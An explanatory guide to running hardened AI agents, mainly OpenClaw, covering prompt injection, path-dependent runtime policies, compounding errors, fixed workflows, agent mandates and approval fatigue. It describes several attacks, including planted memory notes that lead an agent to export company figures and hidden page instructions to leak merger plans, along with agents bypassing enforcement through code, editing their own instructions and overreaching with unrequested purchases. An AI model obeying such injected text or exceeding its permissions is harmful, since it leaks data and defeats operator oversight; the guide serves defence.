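# Running an autonomous AI agent after hardening: behaviour, third-party components, drift and spending

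## What hardening does and what it leaves to the operator

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. For example, a chatbot can explain how to chase an unpaid invoice, while an agent can look up the invoice, write to the customer and schedule the next reminder. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does.

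A careful operator hardens an agent before connecting it to real accounts. Hardening means restricting the agent's configuration, which includes its permissions, the machine it runs on, its keys and passwords, its network access and the version of its software. Administrators have long done the same for servers. But nobody writes out an agent's steps beforehand, so the operator still has a lot to do after the settings are right.

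### One task, step by step

Suppose a company's agent receives the task "invoice order 5120". The language model only produces text, and an ordinary program around it, called the runtime, does everything else. The runtime first assembles the model's input from the operator's standing instructions, earlier messages, the new task and a description of each tool. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a ledger or sends an email.

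As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes it, the model then either writes a reply or outputs a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. Here it requests the record of order 5120. The runtime fetches the record, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may now request the customer's entries in the ledger, then a new invoice for €840, then an email with the invoice attached. The loop ends when the model produces a plain reply instead of another request.

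The model never touches the ledger directly, so a reliable control has to sit in the runtime or beyond it, where the model's text cannot alter it. Some checks of this kind are built in, but they are modest. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent platform, compares each request with the tool's expected format before running it, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. This catches a word where a number belongs, but not a wrong number, such as €8,400 on an invoice that should be for €840. OpenClaw also lets each attempt with a model run for up to 48 hours by default, and a fallback model, if the operator has named one, gets another 48 hours.

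Agents gain abilities from outside mainly through skills and MCP servers. A skill is a reusable package of instructions and code, often written by a third party. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) divides a typical skill into three layers: a description that helps the agent match the skill to a task, instructions in plain language, and resources such as scripts and templates. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. An accounting company might run one to give its customers' agents access to the customers' ledgers.

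All the text for one step has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When a conversation nears that limit, the runtime performs compaction, which, according to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, replaces the older turns with a summary and keeps the recent ones whole. Summaries leave out details, which may include an earlier instruction not to write to a particular customer.

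Anything that must outlast the conversation goes into memory, the notes an agent stores and rereads in later sessions. In OpenClaw these are plain text files, and just before compaction the runtime prompts the model to save anything of lasting value. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers probe a group of OpenClaw agents for two weeks, and found memory between sessions "fairly unreliable". They were using early-2026 software and expected rapid improvement.

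An agent can also start work without receiving a message. OpenClaw has scheduled jobs and a "heartbeat", a background turn in which the agent goes through a checklist, by default every 30 minutes. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* warns that a scheduled job keeps running after the conversation that created it has ended. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, scheduled jobs often failed to run, and the agents rarely gave themselves work this way unless a person explicitly told them to. An operator should not count on jobs continuing to fail or on agents continuing to need explicit instructions.

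The whole loop is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the model wrongly follows text in an email, web page or document as an instruction. This is possible because the operator's instructions and the material the agent is working on both reach the model as text. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise a web page containing hidden instructions to disclose what else is in its context. Restricting who may write to the agent does not remove the problem, since a page or an attachment can contain the instruction. OpenClaw's own security guidance states that prompt injection "is not solved" and describes the operator's written instructions to the model as "soft guidance only".

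A prompt injection can persist in an agent's memory. *Case Study* (2026), a guide to OpenClaw from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example in which an attacker plants two notes there. One tells the agent to gather all relevant data in a single place when it prepares financial reports, and the other tells it to export any data gathered this way to an external backup. Each instruction looks sensible by itself, but together they make the agent send the company's figures to the attacker the next time somebody asks for a report.

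### OpenClaw and its settings

OpenClaw came out in November 2025. People install it on their own computer or a cloud server and give it work through WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and similar apps. It began as a hobby project, and IMDA still calls it experimental and advises against using the open-source version in critical systems. It has spread anyway, with more than 330,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by the time of the survey by Wang and colleagues.

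Much of an OpenClaw agent's behaviour comes from a few text files. AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions, SOUL.md its tone and boundaries, USER.md facts about its user, HEARTBEAT.md the checklist for background turns, and MEMORY.md its long-term notes. The runtime gives the model the operating instructions at every turn, so editing one sentence can be enough to change what the agent does. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab, the research group behind *Agents of Chaos*, describes such a change as involving "no compilation step, no schema, no deploy".

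The agent can also edit these files, including its own operating instructions. This is useful when a user says "stop signing emails with my first name" and the agent records this. It also means that the instructions in force may no longer be the ones the operator approved.

The text files also don't restrict anything by themselves. Shapira and colleagues point out that TOOLS.md is only guidance and has no effect on which tools the agent can use, although it looks like a list of permitted tools. The binding restrictions are in separate settings that the runtime enforces, but an agent can request a lasting change to its configuration. If it is running with what OpenClaw calls Full Access, the software applies any permitted change without asking a person. With tighter settings, the change waits for human approval.

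In May 2026, IMDA found OpenClaw's configuration "permissive by default", while OpenClaw's *Security* says it "ships with conservative defaults". Both descriptions are fair because they concern different settings. An ordinary installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and on most chat channels it sends unknown senders a pairing code instead of an answer. But OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* says that an agent has full access if nobody has set permissions or a sandbox (a closed-off area for running tools) for it. The agent can then reach any file its user account can, and nobody reviews its commands.

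The defaults strictly limit who may talk to the agent but only loosely limit what it may do afterwards. OpenClaw defended this in earlier guidance as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant used by one trusted person. For a business whose agent reads strangers' emails all day, the loose limits on actions matter more than the strict limits on access.

### What each item on a hardening list prevents

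IMDA's list is one of the fuller ones, and most of its technical advice comes under five headings.

Isolation means running the agent on a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance that nobody uses for everyday work. By default, an OpenClaw agent inherits the rights of the user account that installed it, so on a laptop it can reach every file the owner can open, including saved keys and login tokens. Isolation puts those files out of reach if the agent errs or an attacker takes it over. Many operators use a container, a lightweight form of isolation, but it is weaker than it looks because it shares the core of the operating system with everything else on the machine, and software can break out of it. NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026) describes tighter isolation in the company's own version of OpenClaw, where the agent can write to two folders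 and can only read the rest of the system.

Least privilege means granting only the files, applications and tools that the task needs, and never administrator rights. It limits the damage from any mistake or attack. For example, a malicious email cannot get an agent to delete invoices if the agent's account lacks the right to delete them. For the same reason, IMDA prefers several agents with narrow roles to one that can do everything. However, OpenClaw's *Policy as code* warns that tool rules filter by name and do not account for side effects. If an operator forbids the "write" tool but allows "exec", which runs commands on the machine, the agent can still write files by running a command.

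Separate credentials are accounts and keys that exist only for the agent. The operator can cancel them without locking out an employee, and can tell the agent's actions from a person's in the logs. A stricter arrangement keeps the real keys away from the agent. The agent sends its request with a placeholder, and an intermediary swaps in a short-lived key from a secure store. An injected instruction to print all passwords then reveals nothing useful. Replacing keys regularly also limits how long a thief can use one that leaks unnoticed.

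An outbound proxy handles everything the agent sends to the internet. It allows requests only to approved services, limits their rate and records them, so an agent that has accepted a malicious instruction cannot upload the customer list directly to an unknown server. But data can still leave through approved services. If the agent's job is to send email, the proxy has to allow email, and unless somebody has written a rule about content, it will allow an email with the wrong attachment.

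Patches close known flaws in the software. By late April 2026, the vulnerability database OpenCVE listed more than 400 flaws for OpenClaw, or an average of more than two a day since its release. Over 100 were rated "high" severity and more than ten "critical", the class in which a remote attacker can take over the system without logging in. OpenClaw's developers had issued over 100 updates by then. At that rate, an operator can hardly expect to finish patching before the agent starts work.

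IMDA recommends that operators then test their own rules by asking the agent to do things it should not be able to do, because a network restriction can look correct in the configuration and have no effect on the underlying machine. OpenClaw also has a built-in command that checks an installation for common mistakes, though its guidance states, "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup."

### Two invented agents

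The two agents below and all their figures are invented. Both belong to the same small wholesale company and have every measure on the hardening list in place. Each runs on its own virtual machine without administrator rights, uses its own accounts, never holds a real key, reaches the internet only through a proxy and has the latest patches.

The invoicing agent issues 400 invoices a week. It reads orders and the ledger, emails customers and chases late payers.

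| Invoicing agent's tools | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Order database | Read only |
| Ledger, through the accounting supplier's MCP server | Read all entries and create invoices; no deletions, no payments, no changes to bank details |
| Billing mailbox | Read incoming mail; send to any address |
| Third-party skill for laying out invoices | Run inside the sandbox |
| Memory and scheduler | Keep notes on customers; start work every weekday morning; set reminders |

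The outreach agent researches prospects, meaning companies that might become customers. It sends them 1,500 emails a week and handles the replies.

| Outreach agent's tools | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Web search and page reader | Read any public page; submit no forms |
| Sales database | Read and update records of prospects; no deletions, no bulk export |
| Sales mailbox | Read replies; send to any address |
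| Company-data service, through a third party's MCP server | Look up companies, for a fee per lookup |
| Memory and scheduler | Keep notes on prospects; schedule follow-up emails |

These settings are reasonable, but they leave many risks in place. The outreach agent's job requires it to read pages written by strangers. Both agents can write to any address, since new customers and prospects turn up every week. A person could check the outreach agent's emails before they went out, but at one minute per message this would take 25 hours a week.

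Four risks remain after hardening. An agent can do something unwanted within its permissions. For example, the invoicing agent can bill the wrong customer using the same ledger and email rights it needs to bill the right one. A third-party component, whether a skill, an MCP server, a software library or the model itself, can turn out to be malicious or change for the worse after the operator has approved it. The agent's work can drift, meaning it changes over time without anyone deciding it should. The outreach agent's polite follow-ups, for instance, can become pestering even though no setting has changed. Spending can grow out of control, because every pass through the loop costs money and an agent that keeps retrying a failed lookup adds model charges and fees until something stops it.

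## Why fixed settings cannot cover a multi-step workflow

The invoicing agent may read every entry in the ledger and email any address, because its job requires both. Suppose a customer called Hartmann Catering asks for a list of its open invoices. The agent searches the ledger for "Hartmann", finds entries for both Hartmann Catering and an unrelated firm, Hartmann Logistics, and puts them all into one statement. It emails the statement to Hartmann Catering, which now knows what Hartmann Logistics owes. The agent's permissions allowed both the search and the email, and each would have been harmless without the other.

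*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that many of the violations companies worry about depend on an agent's execution path, the ordered record of its steps on one task. In the paper's example, reading a database is harmless, but reading it and then emailing an outsider may leak data, and nobody can tell by inspecting either step alone. Settings fixed in advance can permit or forbid a kind of step, but they cannot depend on what the agent did earlier in the task, because the operator writes them before the task begins.

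### Why nobody can check the steps beforehand

Older business software also reads databases and sends emails, but a programmer has fixed the order of its steps, and a tester can check them before release. Kaptein and colleagues list five properties of agents that rule this out. First, the same agent may do the same task differently on two runs. Second, it chooses its tools, and what to pass to them, as it works. Third, the number of steps varies, in their experience from a handful to thousands. Fourth, an agent that can run code may also change itself, for example by writing a function that sends email directly and so bypasses the email tool the company monitors. Fifth, agents pass work to one another, and two of them can together break a rule that neither breaks alone. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank whose advisory agent and trading agent must not share information about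 pending deals. If the advisory agent reads about a deal and then hands a task to the trading agent, that rule may be broken even though each agent kept to its own permissions.

The first three properties apply fully to both of the wholesale company's agents. The fourth applies less because neither agent has a tool for running arbitrary commands, although the invoicing agent does run a third-party layout skill. The two agents never delegate to each other, but their actions can still conflict. For example, the outreach agent might send a sales pitch to a firm that the invoicing agent is chasing for a debt.

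### What the usual controls can enforce

Companies already use five kinds of control, and Kaptein and colleagues consider each useful but insufficient. The Hartmann statement is a fair test case.

Written instructions make a harmful sequence of actions less likely. The operator can write "never show one customer another customer's invoices", and the agent will usually comply. But if it proposes an email that does so anyway, the prompt cannot stop that email from being sent.

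Access control stops some actions, such as deleting ledger entries, but a restriction applies either always or never. Taking away the agent's access to the ledger or the mailbox would prevent the Hartmann email, but it would also stop all 400 weekly invoices.

Many agent frameworks have built-in guardrails, such as a step in which the model reviews its own draft before sending it. This review can draw on the earlier steps, but it runs inside the agent's own program, so an agent able to write code could bypass it, and the company cannot audit or update it separately. A model that confused the two Hartmanns when it searched may also well confuse them again when it reviews the draft.

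Content filters examine the text of one message at a time and are good at catching card or passport numbers. The Hartmann statement contains only invoice numbers and amounts, as every statement does, so a filter has nothing to flag.

Human approval comes closest to covering a multi-step workflow. Someone who sees the statement next to the customer's record can exercise judgement that no rule can replicate, as Kaptein and colleagues concede. But the reviewer needs to know which ledger entries the agent drew on, and choosing which of the week's emails to hold for review itself requires a rule. That rule will be poor if it cannot depend on the steps the agent took.

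### The argument in symbols

The formal version is short. A path P is a sequence of steps, and each step has a type (a call to the model, a call to a tool or a handover to another agent), an input and an output. A policy is a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ)

which returns a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the next action would break a particular rule. A stands for the agent and its registered details, P for the steps so far, s* for the action the agent proposes, and Σ for a record that covers all the company's agents, for example which of them has opened which confidential files. The function has to be deterministic, so that an auditor who enters the same four inputs a year later gets the same answer.

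Access control is then a special case in which the function returns 0 if the type of s* is on the agent's list of permitted actions, and 1 if it is not. The result does not depend on the path, the content of the action or the shared record. A prompt only changes which actions the model is likely to propose, so it is not a function of this kind.

An operator will usually have several rules, and Kaptein and colleagues combine them into one score for the step:

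v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

Each 1 − π is the chance that the action complies with one rule. Multiplying these chances together (∏) gives the chance that it complies with every rule. Subtracting that from 1 gives v, the chance that it breaks at least one.

This example uses two of the paper's sample rules. The company labels its data by sensitivity from 0 to 5. When the agent proposes to send something outside, the data rule returns the highest level the agent has touched so far, divided by 5. For any other action it returns 0. The length rule limits how long a task can run and returns the step number divided by the maximum, here 100. If the invoicing agent has read ledger entries of level 3 and proposes an email as its 20th step, the data rule gives 0.6 and the length rule gives 0.2, so v = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68.

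| Proposed 20th step | Most sensitive data read so far | Data rule | Length rule | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to a customer | Ledger entries (level 3) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Email to a customer | Public price list (level 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Another ledger search | Ledger entries (level 3) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The first two rows contain the same action and differ only in what came before it, so no list of permitted actions can distinguish them. Calculating the score takes little work because the software can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity level and the step count, instead of going through the whole path at every step. A policy engine, software outside the agent that checks each proposed action before it runs, would then use the score to allow, pause or block the action.

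A score of 0.68 does not mean that 68 out of 100 such emails are leaks. Kaptein and colleagues say that the scores in their own implementation indicate severity and that nobody has yet compared them with actual rates of violation. The formula also gives a true probability only if breaches of the different rules are independent, which is unlikely for rules about the same email. Small scores also add up, so ten rules that each return only 0.1 produce a v of 0.65, and they warn that a large set of rules may block actions that no single rule would block. *SARC* (2026), a later framework that treats the path approach as largely complementary to its own, avoids combining different kinds of rules into one score by sorting them according to the decision they call for (hard limits, soft limits and cases for escalation).

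A more basic problem is that the invoicing agent reads the ledger before almost every legitimate email, so almost every invoice would score at least 0.6, just like the Hartmann statement. The data rule records that the agent has read sensitive data, but not whose. A better rule would compare the customers whose entries the agent has read during the task with the owner of the address it is about to write to. This rule still depends on the path, but its result is yes or no and it needs no probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues expect most practical rules to be like this, and an operator can use their central idea without the probability theory.

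### How well the argument holds up

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper and reports no experiment. Two of its three authors, Kaptein and Khan, work for Kyvvu, whose policy engine is the paper's worked implementation, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that companies need such an engine. That interest doesn't make the paper's logic wrong, but independent tests would have to show how much checking the path helps in practice.

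*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a tool that records which earlier messages and tool results may have influenced each action. In one test, an agent had to summarise an outside document that contained hidden instructions to email top-secret merger plans to a stranger. With only a written warning against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With a rule that blocked external emails once the agent had read both untrusted text and secret data, it never sent them, and it still completed a harmless summary every time. Five trials with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, are weak evidence on their own, but on AgentDojo, a much larger set of prompt-injection tests, the share of successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

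On AgentDojo, with no attacks under way, enforcing the rules cut agents' task completion from 83.7% to 62.5%, a relative drop of about a quarter. Yet in simulated airline customer service, where the rules encoded the airline's own booking policy, enforcement raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. When FORGE blocks an action, it returns an explanation that the agent can use to correct itself. The effect on task completion seems to depend largely on whether the rules fit the job closely or merely forbid a suspicious pattern.

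The merger-plan experiment also provides a counterexample to the path argument. Palumbo and colleagues tried an old military-style clearance rule, under which the agent may read files only up to its own clearance and may email only people with the same clearance or a higher one. This rule depends on the file and the recipient but not on earlier steps, and it also stopped all five leaks. So a check that examines the content of an action can sometimes work without the history. But the clearance rule would block every invoice from the invoicing agent, because the agent needs clearance to read the ledger and its customers don't have that clearance.

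In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,361 rules that 64 popular software projects had written for their coding agents. Only 16% of the rules required a record of earlier events, as in "run the full test suite before committing", but 81% of the projects had at least one such rule. Another 29% of the rules could be decided from a single event and 38% by examining the contents of a file, while the rest concerned matters such as style. A language model did most of the sorting, with people checking a sample of 100, and the proportions may differ for office work. On these figures, most operators will need some rules that depend on earlier events, though such rules are a minority.

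Kaptein and colleagues also admit that their enforcement engine relies on every action passing through it, and an agent that can run code may bypass it. Zheng and colleagues tested this problem with 114 recorded violations, many of them hidden in scripts. Three kinds of check on tool calls caught between 34% and 40% of the violations, and almost none when the forbidden act was inside a harmless-looking auxiliary file. A check in the core of the operating system caught 77%. For a business agent, the easiest remedy is to give it no general tool for running code, and neither of the two example agents has one.

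### How errors add up over a long task

Individual steps can also be wrong, and longer tasks have more steps that can fail. If each of 30 steps independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, the whole run has about an 86% chance (0.995^30) of being free of error. If each of the 400 weekly invoices took 30 steps, about 56 runs a week would contain a mistake. At 99% per step, fewer than half of all runs are free of error once they reach 69 steps, as Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Not all of these mistakes would reach a customer, since an agent can notice and correct an error.

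A mistake at one step often affects later steps, because everything an agent has written or read becomes part of the input for its next step. If two firms are called Hartmann and the agent picks the wrong one at step 5, it will address, total and file the statement for the wrong firm, even if it does each of those later steps correctly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the runs with labels for every step, a wrong step made the next one roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. After a first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake.

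Agents often have the information they need to catch an error before a run fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that the original error entered at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had read or written contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the runs, and nobody has yet checked its labels against human ones. The sample excludes successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes.

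If errors depend on one another, the share of clean runs can be higher or lower than 86%. When errors cluster, more runs may have none, while the runs that do have them go badly wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes outcomes in much this way and calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it stays constant, which would give each agent a half-life like that of a radioactive atom. Ord withdrew this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the risk falls. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) suggests that it rises, because reliability dropped faster on longer tasks than independent errors would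 predict. In November 2026, Zhao showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of success against task length cannot settle the question, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A mixture of hard and easy tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls within every task.

Zhao's experiments are more directly useful to an operator. Zhao tested two openly available models on artificial tasks in which each step could be checked. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, accuracy fell on the first steps, even though these were the same in both versions. This happened in all four experiments, and the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of data in the prompt. If business tasks behave similarly, an agent that receives 40 orders at once will make more mistakes on the first 20 than one that receives only those 20. Starting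 a separate task for each invoice is a simple precaution.

A small model by Wang, Wen and colleagues shows how much correcting errors during a run improves its chance of survival. They assume that each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and that a run containing an error has a 5% chance per step of failing beyond repair. If nothing ever removes an error, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step has a 25% chance of removing it, about 60% survive. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why hardening helps so little here. Permissions limit the damage a mistake can do, but they don't help find it while the agent is still working.

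### Changes that no setting records

Fixed settings would not fully cover a workflow even if the agent took the same steps every time, because what those steps depend on keeps changing.

Inputs and components both change. A search for "Hartmann" may have been safe until last week, when Hartmann Logistics became a customer. If the accounting supplier updates its MCP server to return amounts before tax instead of after tax, the agent will issue wrong invoices even though its permissions haven't changed.

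Models change too, and even a better model can break a working agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025), which drew on interviews with 20 teams that run agents, found that this happens because instructions and tests become tied to one model's behaviour. Some teams therefore kept old models running alongside the new ones.

Prices can change while the agent's work stays the same. Suppose the outreach agent sends 1,500 emails a week and makes one company lookup per email, at 5 cents each. The lookups cost €75 a week. If the provider raises the fee to 20 cents, they cost €300, even though the agent has not exceeded any of its permissions.

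Kaptein and colleagues suggest taking a hash of the agent's definition, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and comparing it at the start of each task. This would show whether the agent had rewritten its own operating instructions, but not whether a supplier had changed something on its server or a provider had updated a model under the same name.

### When a fixed workflow is the better choice

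The path argument depends on the model choosing the steps, which isn't necessary for a narrow job. In a fixed workflow, a programmer writes the sequence in ordinary code, which calls the model only for a small task such as deciding whether an email is a complaint. The Hartmann mistake is then hard to make, because the model never chooses a recipient. The code looks up the customer by number, fetches that customer's entries and sends them to the address on file.

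*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), which concerns customs codes for goods, makes the usual case for this design. When the stages of a task are stable and known in advance, the design makes results more consistent, faults easier to trace and costs easier to control. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) goes further and calls it a category error to leave looping, branching and sequencing to a model, since no model can be guaranteed to carry out a loop exactly as specified. That does not rule out every such use of a model, because employees cannot guarantee it either. A company may reasonably accept a few errors in work that no script could do, but it has no reason to accept them where a script would work.

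*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script and an agent on a real task. Each fetched breast-imaging reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's web portal, then did so again a week later.

| | Fixed script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on whether to download an exam | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
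| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |
| Wrong decisions, out of 456 | 5 | 16 |

Schulz and colleagues traced the script's wrong downloads to a single fault in how it selected part of a page, and corrected it, but they could not explain why the agent missed five reports in the first week and none in the second. The test favoured the script because the portal's layout did not change and the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model. A stronger model might well match the script's accuracy, but a script that makes no calls to a model will probably remain faster and cheaper.

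Teams have also been cautious in practice. Sixteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used structured workflows, and in their wider survey 68% of deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. These answers date from April to November 2025, and teams may have become less cautious since, because models can now work unaided for much longer. Of the survey respondents who had compared an agent with conventional software or human labour, 83% preferred the agent, but all of them had already chosen to deploy one.

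A fixed workflow can handle only the cases its author anticipated. For example, a customer might write that it has paid half of an invoice, is withholding the rest because two crates arrived broken, and wants a corrected invoice made out to its parent company. Unless the workflow has a branch for this, the email goes to a person. A fixed workflow is the better choice if an experienced employee could write down the steps before seeing the particular case and the systems involved rarely change. An agent becomes worth its extra risk when handling exceptions would take up most of somebody's day.

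By this test, most of the invoicing agent's work should not be left to the model's discretion. Turning an order into an invoice follows the same steps every time, whereas answering customers about late payments does not. The company can keep the agent and give it one tool, written in ordinary code, that takes an order number, creates the invoice and sends it to the address on file. Schulz and colleagues recommend this approach and did something similar in their own agent, where ordinary code filtered the exams, captured the reports and checked for duplicates. The outreach agent needs more freedom because every prospect's website is different, but code can still determine when a follow-up is due and whether the prospect has asked not to be contacted.

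The operator can also postpone the choice. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a method in which an agent does the work first, and the paths that prove reliable later become fixed workflows. Token use (tokens are the word fragments by which providers charge for models) then falls from between 10,000 and 50,000 per run to none. In *Compiled AI* (2026), the model writes the code for part of a workflow in advance, and the code must pass validation before use. In *Sapien* (2026), the operator describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, and the engine allows a call only if the path so far, with that call added, could still become one of them. Permitting only one sequence amounts to a fixed workflow, but the operator can permit many and leave the agent considerable choice.

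Moving steps into code does not protect an operator from outside changes. The supplier's server can still start returning different amounts, and a new model may sort emails differently. Prompt injection remains possible wherever the model reads a stranger's text, but it can do much less. If the model's only task is to label an email as a complaint, a question or a payment notice, a hidden instruction can cause a wrong label but cannot add a recipient.

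## Setting the agent's limits and enforcing them at each step

Moving the routine steps into code leaves the agent with the work that needs judgement, such as answering a customer who disputes a bill. The operator still has to decide what the agent may do on its own judgement and prevent it from doing anything more.

Singapore's government has published some of the most detailed advice on this in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the country's digital ministry, presented the first version on 22 January 2026 as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May, was updated on 5 June and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, and the wholesale company will need to depart from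 it in one important respect.

### Writing the mandate

A mandate is a short written statement of what an agent is for, what it may do alone, and who owns it. The one for the invoicing agent could read like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Invoice every shipped order within one working day and collect payment politely |
| Owner | The head of accounts; the office manager as deputy |
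| Permitted | Read orders and ledger entries; create and send invoices; send reminders; answer customers' questions about their own invoices |
| Forbidden | Change bank details; show one customer another's data; agree to discounts; threaten legal action; change its own instructions or permissions |
| Whose instructions count | The owner's and the deputy's, through the company's internal chat. Emails from customers are requests to handle under the rules above |

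The agent's purpose helps with cases the lists miss. If the agent starts recommending products in its payment reminders, it breaks none of the prohibitions, but selling is outside its purpose.

The agent's owner should be a person colleagues can phone. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to someone accountable for it, and keeping a central list of all agents and their permissions so that forgotten ones don't keep running. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. Larger companies divide the responsibility. At the accounting firm PwC in Singapore, one person is accountable for whether a report-drafting agent is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the agent, and staff check each draft before using it. In a small company, the head of accounts may do most of this alone.

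Operators are most likely to leave out the last row of the table. If a customer asks for a copy of its own invoice, the agent can send one because the mandate permits it. If a customer asks for all future invoices for Hartmann Logistics to go to a new address, the agent can make the change, but the sender may have no authority over that account. Security engineers call a program that misuses its legitimate powers for the wrong person a "confused deputy". *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists this among the main threats to agents that work with a user's own files and accounts.

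### Sorting actions into three groups

How much freedom an agent should have to take an action depends on whether anyone can undo it, how much money it involves and whom it affects. An agent can easily move a rescheduled internal meeting back to its original time, but it can't take back an email to a customer, even if it can send an apology.

The clearest example in the Singapore framework comes from Dayos, a company that automates office work. Before letting an agent handle its internal IT requests, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, Dayos judged that a mistake would be minor and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections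 to the chart of accounts, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

This description comes from Dayos itself and includes no error rates. Password resets seem an odd choice for the lowest group, because a reset granted to an impostor gives them the account, and reversing it later does not undo whatever they have read. An action should count as reversible only if the operator can undo its consequences as well as the setting.

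IMDA lists sending communications, along with payments and permanent deletion, among the irreversible actions that may need human approval. IMDA's OpenClaw guide goes further and advises against letting an agent send external messages on an organisation's behalf without review. Following this literally would require a person to review all 400 invoices and 1,500 sales emails every week, so the agents would save little work. The company therefore makes an exception for messages whose recipient and content ordinary code can check.

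| | Does alone | Waits for approval | Never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoicing agent | Sends an invoice under €5,000 that matches the order, to a known customer's address on file; sends two reminders | Sends a larger invoice, a first invoice to a new customer, or one showing different bank details; agrees to a later payment date | Deletes ledger entries; changes bank details; sends one customer's data to another |
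| Outreach agent | Researches prospects; sends an approved message to a company on the approved list; follows up twice | Uses a new message; answers a complaint or a question about price; writes to an existing customer | Promises prices or delivery dates; writes to anyone who has opted out |

Sending an invoice appears in two groups because its risk depends on the amount and the recipient. The €5,000 threshold is a practical one, which the company can set by sorting last quarter's invoices by amount and seeing how many of the largest the reviewer has time to check. The company also needs a weekly limit on the total invoiced to each customer. Otherwise, the agent could send two €4,500 invoices without review, even though a single €9,000 invoice would need it.

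Any action missing from the table should wait for approval or fail. IMDA recommends refusing by default when an agent tries a new action that no approval rule covers, or when the approver cannot be reached.

### How many approvals a person can handle

Reviewing all 400 invoices at three minutes each would take 20 hours a week, while reviewing only the 40 or so that the rules select by amount, new customer or changed bank details would take two, plus time for requests to pay later. Saving time is a good reason to review only those 40, but a better one is that nobody reads 400 invoices a week carefully.

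After enough approval requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic is an AI company, and Claude Code is its programming agent, which long asked users to approve each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request during each session showed a plainly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

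Anthropic published these figures while replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also worked in a practice environment where they had little to lose. A bookkeeper signing off her own company's invoices may well check more carefully, but her attention would probably still slip over hundreds of nearly identical documents.

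People outside software do better than this, though not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the seven overreaching ones. About a third let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested. The 40% probably includes some sincere approvals as well as inattentive ones, since 88% were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm the flight.

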